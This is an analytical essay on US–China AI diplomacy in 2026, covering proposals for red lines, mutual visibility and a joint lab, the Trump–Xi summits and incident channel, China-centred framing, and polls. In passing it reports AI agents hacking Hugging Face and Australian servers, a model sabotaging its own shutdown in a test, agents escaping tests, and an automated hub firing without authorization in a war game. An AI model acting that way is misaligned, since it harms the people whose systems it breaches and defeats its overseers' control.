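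Similar ideas had appeared earlier in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which proposed early-warning thresholds for a set of red lines. The red lines came from a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Wagman adds a more explicit way for rivals to slow down.

The main objection is that many of the warning signs would appear inside companies. If AI were doing 80 percent of a Chinese laboratory's research and Beijing reported 40 percent, Washington might not find out. An American company could make a similar false report. Either government, if its own companies were ahead, would also be tempted to argue that a warning sign had not quite appeared.

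Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating likely enough to be found, and its consequences serious enough, that obeying becomes the better choice. Existing methods could detect some of the signs. Power meters could help detect a large increase in training, and independent evaluators inside companies could see how much research was being done by AI.

The United States and China also have some common ground on reporting accidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California and New York require companies to report serious AI safety incidents, and that Chinese rules require rapid reports too. Companies report to their own governments under these laws, so Washington and Beijing would still have to decide what to share with each other.

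Wagman's background is in fighting money laundering. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publicly lists countries with poor controls, which makes banks more cautious about doing business with them. In an earlier article for Fortune (Wagman, 2026), she argued that people who have coordinated countries that distrust each other should help design AI rules.

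That model would work differently here. A small country may change its laws to get off the list, but the United States and China are too large to shut out so easily. The most realistic penalty for cheating would be that the other country dropped its own limits too. This could deter a government that truly feared the danger, but not one that expected to win the resulting race.

### Thorbecke's mutual visibility

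Thorbecke asks for less and does not expect a sweeping agreement. She wants each government to know enough about the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for reckless development. She would keep talks about AI separate from tariffs and chip sales.

Much of the work could happen outside formal diplomacy. Since 2023, Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial meetings on AI, some with officials attending in a private capacity. Thorbecke wants many more of these meetings, and she wants companies to disclose accidents, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents attacked it.

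Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends that the two sides regularly exchange research and plans for assessing models, without either having to make a concession in return. They might discuss red lines later, after building some confidence.

In September 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent tried this approach, proposing an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials without including chip controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within about a week, the two governments agreed to an incident channel and a dialogue (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The speed suggests that leaving out chip controls made an agreement easier to reach.

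But knowing what a rival is doing doesn't stop the rival. Two governments could exchange alarming test results every month and keep racing. The information could even make matters worse if one learned that the other was closer to a dangerous breakthrough than it had thought. Thorbecke answers that governments without information will assume the worst. This is reasonable, but it is only reassuring to the extent that each government is being more careful than the other believes.

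It may also be hard to find the right person to talk to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with an interest in the subject, and says none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. An American official might get a frank account from one agency without learning what the others plan.

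Keeping chips out of the talks would become much harder if they led to a verified agreement. Inspectors would need a list of China's chips, and an honest list would include hundreds of thousands that were smuggled in. Washington could use that list to track down the suppliers. Beijing would probably need a promise that the United States wouldn't use it to enforce export controls, and negotiating that promise would mean bargaining over chips.

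### A laboratory that both countries own

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to reach the AI frontier together. Like Ferguson, they fear that a country falling behind might attack. But they reject disarmament because a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose its civilian benefits.

Sharing models would not by itself solve the problem, because either country could give its rival an older model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory that would always have the best model in the world, perhaps by merging companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

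Both governments would put their AI investments into the laboratory and give it more computing power than any competitor. The laboratory would train one model and then adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would split the computing power for running the model roughly equally, because a country with far more copies could still dominate the other.

Under the plan, both governments would still be tempted to cheat. American and Chinese staff would learn the joint laboratory's best methods, and either government could use them in a secret project at home. Each country would have to look for hidden data centers in the other to be sure the laboratory was still ahead.

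Goldstein and Salib would presumably reply that a secret project could not easily beat a laboratory with the best researchers and the most chips from both countries. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a project that needed 100,000 chips to take the lead, but perhaps not of finding a much smaller one that got ahead through a clever new method.

The United States would also give up more than China, because an equal split would erase most of its large lead in computing power. Goldstein and Salib write that the only loss from making peace is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Dodge and Hochberg would see a much larger loss, since China would get American methods and computing power at once and could keep the methods if it later left the agreement.

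## What the 2026 summits produced and how commentators judged them

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which is far more modest than a shared laboratory or inspections of data centers. The meetings are still a small test of commentators' predictions, since Friedman expected a shared danger to bring the two countries together and others thought no deal was available.

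### Beijing in May

Trump's visit ran from May 13 to 15. Specialists had been watching for progress on issues ranging from export controls to AI safety, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum published by Stanford University.

The best-known result was the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House used it in a fact sheet dated May 17, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, to describe what the two countries should build. The two countries define the phrase differently, as noted in the full title of a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

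Two days after the fact sheet, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question at a press briefing that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, gives no date or agenda for the dialogue. The agreement was closer to a revival than a breakthrough, because the two governments had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024.

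The summits produced more on trade. The two governments created a Board of Trade to bargain over "non-sensitive goods", such as farm products and consumer goods. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it "a management device" and says it seems to leave AI, advanced chips, Taiwan and export controls "outside the room". That is partly good news for anyone who wants AI safety kept apart from tariffs, but it also postponed the dispute over chips, which Beijing treats as the measure of American intentions.

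The Heritage Foundation, a hawkish Washington think tank, judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the summit had produced few major new deals and left the strategic competition unchanged. It expected later meetings to manage tensions and test commitments, not to resolve the main conflicts. Scholars at Fudan University were more hopeful, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". The two verdicts are easy to reconcile because the Fudan scholars were judging what might follow from the summit, not what the leaders had signed, as Heritage was.

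### What commentators wanted from the next round

By September, according to Asia Times, people expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda in Washington. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. The claim about motive is doubtful, since the United States still led in models and chips, but the prediction came true in November.

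Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment took a middle position in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), published in Time magazine six days before the leaders' talks. They accept that neither country is ready to slow down but argue that the two countries "still have plenty to talk about". They ask less of the two governments than Friedman does, because they do not require agreement on how AI should behave or how fast it should develop.

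Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary when her department issued the 2022 chip controls, made a similar argument a week after the talks. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, Raimondo (2026) wants America to "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with it on the risks. Her position is some evidence that people can support both chip controls and safety talks, though Beijing finds the combination much less natural.

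Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of Indeed, was the angriest of the group. Technology executives and politicians were claiming that any slowdown would let China gain ground in an existential race, which Hyams called "a self-serving con". He saw the real threat as accelerationism, the belief that society should deliberately speed up technological development. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives and was "a form of murder". Hyams thought accelerationists began invoking competition with China because that argument was politically unpopular.

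His case has several parts, and they vary in strength:

- The administration cannot really fear China, because it reopened sales of Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies. This is a fair charge of inconsistency against the White House, but not against Anthropic or the Wall Street Journal's editors, who opposed the sales.
- China is far behind, since its companies own an estimated 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Ownership understates what they can use, because they also rent chips abroad.
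- Chinese developers advance largely by distilling American models, so if America slows down, "they are likely to slow down" too.
- Beijing already restrains its own industry. It has rules on deepfakes and on protecting children, and a Chinese court has ruled that companies cannot replace workers with AI.

The argument from distillation is the most interesting because it defends a pause using the race-to-win camp's own frequent complaint that Chinese laboratories copy American models. If Chinese laboratories depend on copying, an American pause would let them catch up but not pull ahead. That is only partly reassuring, because they also do original research and some would probably keep going.

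Hyams also argues that America responded to the atomic bomb by leading "the single greatest global collaboration in human history", not by handing out the technology and removing the rules. The United States did help build international controls, but it was also building thousands of warheads. This history fits the idea of competing and cooperating at once better than the idea that the race was a con.

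### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng laid the groundwork when they met on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. They discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

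Trump and Xi held talks at the White House four days later. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He also called for joint efforts against misuse and said that AI must stay under human control. The line about guarding against each other was presumably aimed at American export controls. The leaders also discussed North Korea and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

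News reports of the outcome seem to conflict. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) said the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement", although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Other reports led with a new dialogue and a new channel. Timing probably explains most of the difference. Kelly and colleagues had posted their article by early evening on September 25, but the White House did not publish its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), until about 11:30 that night.

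The rest of the difference depends on what counts as an agreement. The two governments set up ways to talk but announced no limit on what either country may build, sell or deploy.

China published its own list of eight results the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh, and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta was eighth. The American wording below is from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

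| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Warning system | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both countries agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

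Apart from the name, the substance is nearly identical, which suggests that the negotiators had settled it in some detail. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to machines far smarter than people. The White House reported that China had agreed to use the term, but within a day China's list used "AI" throughout. The two governments differed even on this minor term, and a treaty with thresholds and inspections would contain dozens of definitions that mattered a great deal.

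Neither version explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

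These details would decide whether the channel was useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese government network, as OpenAI's model did with Australian servers. The company may discover this before Washington does, and may want to consult its lawyers before reporting the breach. If Beijing finds the intruder before anyone calls, the warning will look like an excuse. A useful channel would need companies to report very quickly and an official with the authority to pass their reports on to Beijing.

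China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries are to conclude "as soon as possible". The memorandum received less attention than the AI channel but may matter more for preventing escalation. If a warship's automated defenses fired by mistake, naval officers would need to talk to each other long before AI specialists had worked out what went wrong.

### Shenzhen in November, and Miami to come

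In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That was more specific than anything in the September texts. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and companies can exchange testing methods without any government requiring them to test.

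The formal AI talks were still due when Trump and Xi met on November 19, a week after the speech, in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump called for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Even in this Xinhua report, the two leaders use different terms. The report does not mention any sessions or results of the new dialogue.

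The most substantial claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the following day that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Xinhua's account does not mention military AI. It reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer.

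Bessent also gave two versions of the rule in a single sentence, saying that people would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI could not act alone in "major military actions". The first version is much stricter. The automated hub in the Hoover Institution's war game would break it by firing one unauthorized shot at one ship. Under the second, a government could argue that a single defensive shot was not a major action, even though that shot nearly started a war in the game.

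In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day the two presidents met. Washington was following the advice to win the race and the advice to build trust in the same week, and Bessent saw no conflict between them.

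Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably dominate, because the truce that limits the two countries' tariffs expires on January 10.

### The verdicts

Most commentators thought the summits had produced little, but they disagreed about whether that mattered. After the Washington summit, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the two governments "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. On that view, even an uneventful meeting is useful because officials will already know whom to call when a crisis comes. Prescott, by contrast, saw the summits as mostly ceremony.

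Friedman, the columnist most invested in the idea, does not seem to have been reassured. A few days after the summit, El País in Uruguay ran his column calling for people to sound the alarm about AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was more positive, saying that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

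After Shenzhen, several analysts concluded that Xi had gained more than Trump from the year's meetings. Kuo Yu-jen, a China specialist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, thought Xi had achieved the Communist Party's goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group consultancy (not the Stanford writer of the same name) said that China had gained room on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had "gained nothing" strategically. Both spoke to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

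These criticisms are stronger on trade than on AI. China had delivered only a fraction of its promised purchases of farm goods other than soybeans, and its rare-earth shipments remained far below their earlier level. On AI, neither government was in a hurry. Trump told the same gathering in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules, so he had little reason to blame Xi for the lack of them. The embargo had also just become tighter, at least for rented chips, and a working incident channel would benefit both countries.

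Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese had learned to fulfill a promise "step by step" rather than all at once, which preserves their leverage if Washington turns tougher. He expected the Miami meeting to be mainly about stability, "and that's enough". Rogers Pay, of the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, judged the Shenzhen meeting more favorably than most commentators did. She described it as a significant step given the American midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal, either of which could have derailed it.

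### Which forecasts held

The cautious forecasts were the most accurate. In a brief published on September 9, the Heritage Foundation (2026) told readers to treat the Washington summit as "a maintenance check" on the promises made in Beijing and to expect few major announcements. Chen Xia, the columnist in Shandong, had predicted a handful of toothless clauses on managing risk. Both forecasts were close to the actual outcome. Heritage also expected few substantive new topics, and the incident channel is a modest exception.

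Friedman's claim that a shared danger would force the two countries together has mixed support. The idea of an incident channel gained support in September, after months in which AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked into companies, and the two governments agreed on it within about a week. That is roughly the sequence he would expect. But the incidents aren't necessary to explain a dialogue on AI risk, since Biden and Xi had started one before any of them happened. "Force" is also too strong a word, because the arrangement left both governments free to carry on as before.

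An anonymous former official said there was no deal to be had on AI. Nothing that happened in Washington or Shenzhen has contradicted that claim if the official meant an agreement to limit AI, but it was wrong within days if a hotline counts as a deal.

Others worried that AI safety would become another item to trade for soybeans and chips. This has not clearly happened. The governments kept the incident channel separate from chip controls, and the AI track continued despite the new American restrictions in November. But Bessent runs both sets of talks for the United States, and he worked with He Lifeng to prepare the AI channel alongside the trade package. If Beijing also delivers its AI promises step by step, American officials will find it hard to tell caution about AI from bargaining over tariffs. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the chip curbs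 and the unfinished tariff deal to test the détente, so the coming weeks may show how well the separation holds.

These few meetings don't support many further conclusions. Trump faced midterm elections in November and Xi was about to host a summit, so each had reasons unrelated to AI for wanting a friendly result. A communication channel also commits a government to so little that it would accept one whether it meant to race or to cooperate, so the channel's existence doesn't show which Washington or Beijing has chosen. The first serious incident would reveal more, especially if the government responsible reported it before the other found out.

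## How the China frame changed the risks and remedies discussed

Trump and Xi discussed AI as a matter for their two governments, and most foreign-affairs writers have approached it the same way. Framing a subject means stressing some parts of it over others, which can affect which dangers people notice and which solutions they consider. A columnist who treats AI mainly as a contest with China may have less to say about models escaping their developers' control or workers losing their jobs to AI.

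### Ten texts compared

The table covers ten texts from 2023 to 2026, at most one per writer. Four make the case for winning the AI race, three call for the United States and China to agree on limits, and three are by writers in Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China. The selection is small and deliberately varied, so it can show patterns but not how common they are. The last column gives one important point that each writer omits or does not explain.

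| Text | Danger put first | Who causes it | Remedy | Left out or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | An AI race without limits | Rival governments and competing companies | US–China talks, safety tests by companies, eventually an international agency | How to agree within a few years, when nuclear arms control took decades |
| Friedman, September 2025 | Powerful AI that nobody can trust | Criminals, and AI itself | A shared referee inside every AI system | Taiwan and chip controls |
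| Waller, 2025 | Chinese dominance, including a drone attack on American bombers | Chinese agents | Faster AI development without licenses or other preventive rules | How faster AI development would protect an air base |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Repression and coercion with advanced AI | China's government | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, wider use of American AI | How more computing power would produce a lead of one or two years |
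| Ferguson, June 2026 | A war that the AI race provokes | Two governments and a handful of companies | Détente, and an end to public releases of ever stronger models | Whether China could build a Mythos-level model first |
| Capri, 2026 | A military AI race | Washington and Beijing | A coalition of middle powers | How the coalition would restrain either military |
| Lo, 2026 | Job losses | American technology companies | The social responsibility Lo sees in China | Political freedom |
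| New York Times editorial board, July 2026 | Chinese hacking with a model like Mythos | Hackers linked to China | Keeping the best chips from China, and better relations with allies | Talks with Beijing |
| Dodge and Hochberg, July 2026 | A Chinese lead, helped by a treaty that Beijing would break | The Communist Party | Denying China chips, software and skilled people | How to police rented chips without inspections |
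| Qing Yuan, November 2026 | A range, from fake recordings to loss of control | Criminals, AI itself and "certain countries" | The United Nations and a new organization in Shanghai | An authoritarian government taking the lead |

### Loss of control

All four race-to-win texts treat China's power as the main risk, but two come from people who also know that humans could lose control of AI. Dodge and Hochberg describe the test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown, and Anthropic's chief executive has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. Both texts still aim their remedies at China, but keeping chips out of Shanghai would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

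Anthropic would argue that a lead over China gives American companies time to make AI safe. On this view, the risk of losing control of AI is a reason to stay ahead. But the three policies in Anthropic's favorable scenario all concern the size of the lead and don't address how companies should use that time.

Writers can discuss US–China relations and still address the danger of losing control of AI. Those who want an agreement pay more attention to it. Friedman built much of his 2025 argument on AI misbehaving on its own, Ferguson compared humanity's prospects with those of farm horses, and Kissinger and Allison feared machines that set their own objectives. Qing Yuan, writing in a Communist Party journal, warned of a threat to human survival.

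Friedman did set it aside in May 2026, when he was most worried about hackers. But he was arguing for cooperation with Beijing at the time, so Mythos Preview's hacking ability explains the change better than fear of Chinese dominance does.

### Domestic rules, export controls and summits

Eight of the ten remedies depend mainly on foreign policy, through export controls, an agreement or an international body. The exceptions are Lo's, which concerns how companies treat workers, and Waller's, which calls for fewer rules at home.

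Some of the eight also ask for action at home, such as the safety tests Kissinger and Allison wanted. Ferguson would limit public releases, and he complains that the US government has resisted states' attempts to regulate AI and left the job to Congress.

An agreement with Beijing would need domestic rules, because Washington cannot promise that American companies will test their models unless it has the power to make them. Export controls don't require that power, since officials can block sales to China without regulating American developers. The race-to-win argument therefore fits more easily with light regulation at home. The two don't have to go together, though, and Amodei now wants both chip controls and legal speed limits.

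The argument can also lead to public spending. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

### Jobs, bias and company power

Only Lo puts jobs first, and none of the ten puts bias (such as software that unfairly rejects job applicants) first. Company power gets more attention. Ferguson thinks the companies are as hard to restrain as Mafia families, and Friedman later accused them of not being candid about their own models.

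These gaps are wide compared with the public debate. In April 2026, advocacy organizations urged a group of Democrats to reject money from an industry-backed political committee. Their letter listed rising costs, harms to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few technology companies, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

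The China frame may not explain all of this. Foreign-affairs columnists seldom wrote about hiring software before they wrote about Chinese AI, so they may be leaving such subjects to colleagues. A fair test would compare what the same columnists say about AI when China is the subject and when it is not.

A comparison with China can even bring labor back into the discussion. Lo uses it to criticize American employers, and Hyams cites a Chinese court ruling that companies may not replace workers with AI. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment points out that China's recent rules deal with AI-related job losses and psychological harm to users, but his point is that a country can regulate AI and still compete.

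### Countries outside the rivalry

Capri and Qing Yuan give other countries a large part in governing AI. In the rest of the table, those countries appear mostly as suppliers or customers. The New York Times board values allies for their chip companies, and Anthropic mentions poorer countries as places where Chinese data centers might spread. Friedman would open his trade zone to every country, but under rules written by Washington and Beijing.

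In *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, published in the South China Morning Post, University of Hong Kong philosopher Brian Wong (2025) criticizes this habit. He argues that no single power can dominate a world of interdependent economies, where smaller players increasingly shape how technology is made and regulated.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Support for regulating AI was strongest in China, Britain and the United States, and weakest in India and South Africa, where many people still favored it. Germany and Brazil fell in between. An agreement between Trump and Xi could set rules for all seven countries without consulting Britain, Germany, Brazil, India or South Africa.

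The columnists' focus on the United States and China is partly justified, because the two countries have most of the leading models and computing power. It becomes misleading when a remedy depends on other countries. Chip controls, for example, would have failed long ago without Dutch and Japanese help.

### Research on race language

Researchers worried about talk of an AI race before ChatGPT existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish an actual race from the rhetoric of one, and argue that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. The paper assesses possible dangers but does not measure effects. Its warning about corner-cutting resembles what Kahl and Mitre later called a "race to the bottom".

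*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, as concluding that the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In his 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that the real contest is among American developers.

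According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many of the prominent people who promote the race story have a motive to do so, because they stand to gain from it through investments and looser rules.

The phrase "almost entirely" now looks too strong. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to AGI, Alibaba's chief executive wants superintelligence, and some Chinese commentators also describe a race. The point about motives holds up better, although a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it.

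*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China was not racing at first, American talk of a race could give it a reason to start. The evidence is anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the 2025 AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan to win the race. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer reports this in an article that draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the account is not independent support for his view.

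*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) used manual and automated analysis of 3,055 news texts to compare how The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post framed the US–China AI contest. CSET tracked four ways of framing AI in articles and found that the "Killer Robots" frame peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the "Competition" frame, and later became the rarest of the four. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed academic and policy writing and concluded that officials and pundits largely produced the cold-war story by treating AI as a matter of national security.

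None of these studies isolates columnists, and none measures what their columns do to readers. Nobody appears to have published a study that does.

### Experiments on opinion

The closest experiment is from 2019. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every American respondent read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

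- a National Security Council official saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking giving the same warning and appealing to a common humanity

The Musk article lowered agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. The other two articles barely changed answers, so the race-to-win message did not persuade people in this test, possibly because they had heard it before. The experiment also cannot show the effect of race language by itself, because even participants given no article had just read that a race was beginning.

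GovAI suggested that later studies test op-eds. This is sensible, since a 2018 study had found that newspaper op-eds could change readers' opinions on other subjects for a long time.

A conservative polling group, America's New Majority Project, found a larger effect from mentioning China. At first, 19 percent of Americans wanted policies that allowed rapid AI development, and 66 percent preferred limits. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for the fastest possible development rose to 33 percent and support for limits fell to 50 percent.

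The result suggests that the China argument can change opinion, but the design is weak. The pollsters asked the same people twice, with no comparison group, and some respondents may have changed their answers because the new question hinted that they should. The organization gives neither a date nor a sample size for the poll.

Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a newer experiment, varied where a technology came from in a pilot with 199 Americans. The average score for encouraging the use of an advanced technology was 3.5 when it was American and 2.6 when it came from a competitor. This supports Friedman's expectation that people will distrust a rival's AI products, but it does not test whether talk of a race changes what people want from their own government.

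RAND researchers asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to run very capable AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 72 percent rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Even so, the most popular of the institutions offered were multinational and public-private partnerships.

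Respondents who worried more about China also tended to trust national institutions more. With each extra point of concern, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 14 percent, so they were more than three times as high at a concern of 10 as at a concern of 1. Choosing a multinational partnership had no clear link to worry about China. This correlation is what one would expect if the China frame led people toward national solutions, but it could also arise because people who already trust the US government are more inclined to worry about China.

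### What voters say about racing and slowing

In most American polls, people prefer safety rules to speed, though the polls' sponsors have different interests. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with an institute Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's competitiveness. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll, and Change Research, a commercial polling company, published *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), campaigns for AI safety.

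| Source | Choice offered | Rules or caution | Speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules even if they slow innovation, or fewer rules to stay competitive | 62% | 20% |
| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
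| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| America's New Majority Project, undated | Limits, or the fastest possible development, after hearing about China | 50% | 33% |

The wording varies too much for a precise comparison. Few people will choose "no regulation" when the other option is safety standards, and those two options leave out the moderate rules that politicians usually argue about.

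In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than not. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of actors, musicians and writers.

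Voters have not rejected the race, however. In the March 2025 survey, 65 percent thought it worthwhile to try to preserve America's lead over China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important and 22 percent said it mattered little or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 percent to 34 percent), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

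Many Americans also wrongly believe that China is ahead in AI. In the same survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, and only 12 percent thought the United States was. A politician who wants to protect America's lead must therefore first persuade many voters that the United States is ahead.

### The order Trump postponed

The clearest case of the China argument affecting policy is the AI order of May 2026. On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called it off about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already in the air.

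The draft was mild. Most of it directed government agencies to improve their defenses against AI-assisted hacking. It also directed officials to design a voluntary program in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The draft ruled out any licensing requirement, according to the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

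Trump publicly gave the American lead over China as his reason for postponing the order, Binkley (2026) reported that day in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

There are other accounts of why Trump changed his mind. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him to argue that the voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also pressed him. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Politico also reported that the top chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. More than one of these explanations may be true, so Trump's statement proves that he used the China argument but not that it was his main reason.

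On June 2, Trump signed an almost identical order. The main change was that the review period fell from 90 days to 30 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Senator Bernie Sanders said the voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, worried that it gave officials new ways to control AI.

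A 90-day wait could matter in a close race because it would use up nearly all of the 93-day American lead in released models that Raschka measured. A 30-day wait would use up about a third of it. But a company could still use its new model to build the next one during the review, while Chinese developers would have to wait before they could distill it. The delay would reduce American companies' sales more than the United States' technical lead.

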